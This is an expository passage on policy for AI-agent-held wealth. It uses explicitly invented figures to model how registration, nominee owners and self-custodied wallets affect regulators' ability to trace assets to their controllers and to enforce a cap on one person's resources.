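Nobody has measured how much of the wealth held through agents investigators could trace. The numbers below are invented, and serve only to show how the parts fit together. To attribute an asset to its controller, an investigator has to connect the account to an agent, the agent to a registered person, and that person to whoever gives the orders. For each place where agents hold assets, multiply its share of the total value by the chance that each of these links holds, then add the results:

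traced share = Σ (value share × account link × registration link × controller link)

| Where the assets are | Share of value | Account to agent | Agent to registered person | Registered person to controller | Traced, as a share of all assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | 40% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 23.9% |
| Exchange wallets | 30% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 15.1% |
| Self-custodied wallets | 20% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.4% |
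| Computing accounts | 10% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.9% |
| All | 100% | | | | 44% |

Most of the links seem fairly reliable, but investigators would trace less than half of the value because they lose track of an asset if any one link fails.

If a government makes agent registration perfect, so that the registration link is 1 everywhere, the traced share rises to 54 per cent. If it leaves registration alone and improves the controller link from 0.7 to 0.9, the share rises to 57 per cent. Partial progress against nominees therefore achieves more than perfect registration of agents. Perfect registration doubles the result for self-custodied wallets, but that adds only 1.4 points, and in banks, which hold the most money, the registration link was already 0.9. Better identification of controllers raises every row by 29 per cent.

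Which link to improve first depends on the starting values. With many unregistered agents and few nominees, registration would come first. In this example, raising the controller link to 0.85 would match the effect of perfect registration, and doing both would give 69 per cent. Even if both links were perfect, the total would reach only 77 per cent, mainly because investigators could connect so few self-custodied wallets to any agent.

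Improving the controller link is probably the more expensive job. Keatinge and Moiseienko argue in *For Whose Benefit?* that either the state or regulated intermediaries must verify owners' names and bear the cost. Tax Justice Network suggests fairly cheap automatic checks for cases such as a person with no declared income who owns a very profitable company, or one person who owns thousands of companies. These checks would catch a poor clerk who owns 300 companies, but not if the companies were divided among 300 clerks who each seemed a plausible owner.

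Owners would also react to compulsory registration. The whole gain from perfect registration would disappear if more owners hired nominees and the controller link fell from 0.7 to about 0.58, or if owners moved 18 of the 40 percentage points in banks to self-custodied wallets. Keatinge and Moiseienko make a similar point about companies and trusts, arguing that regulating one kind of vehicle at a time lets owners switch to another.

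### When the links fail together

Multiplying the numbers assumes that a failure at one link is unrelated to failures at the others. If the same assets tend to fail at several links, fewer assets fail overall. The traced share in the example could range from 36 per cent, if each link loses different assets, to 60 per cent, if the losses overlap as much as possible. An investigator with good data would avoid the problem by measuring each link only among assets that had passed the earlier ones.

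Some overlap is likely, because a person who hires a nominee will probably avoid banks as well. That would raise the traced share, but the assets still missing would belong largely to the people investigators most want to find. An average can hide this. Suppose that people who are not hiding own three quarters of the value and have a controller link of 0.9, while people who are hiding own the rest and have a link of 0.1. The average is still 0.7 and, if both groups use the same mix of accounts, the traced share is still 44 per cent. But investigators would trace 57 per cent of the first group's assets and only 6 per cent of the second's.

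A government could then improve its average by perfecting its records of honest people, but that alone would lift the controller link only to 0.775. To reach 0.9, it would also have to identify the controller behind at least 60 per cent of the hidden group's assets, so the target is far harder to meet than it looks from the average.

### What this means for a limit on one person's resources

Suppose a law barred anyone from controlling more than $100 million through AI agents. A regulator could count only the assets it had traced to each person. If it traced 44 per cent of all assets, someone with an average mix of assets could hold about $225 million before appearing to reach the limit. Raising the share to 57 per cent would lower that to $175 million. Someone who kept everything in self-custodied wallets, of which the regulator traces 7 per cent, could hold about $1.4 billion.

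These are averages, and for a single controller the result may be all or nothing. If Mary registers all her agents through one clerk and nobody discovers the arrangement, everything the agents hold counts towards the clerk's limit instead of hers. With five clerks, she can use their five limits as well as her own.

The regulator could lower the limit to $44 million to allow for what it misses, but this would penalize owners who declare everything. They would have to stop at $44 million, while Mary could get around the lower limit by using more clerks.

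It would be better to restrict assets whose controller nobody has verified. Banks, exchanges and computing companies could cap each unverified account at, say, $10,000. Mary would then need 10,000 accounts to control $100 million through such accounts. Her agents could open them in an afternoon if each took only an email address, but if each required a different person to show their face, she would have to recruit 10,000 people, any of whom might expose her.
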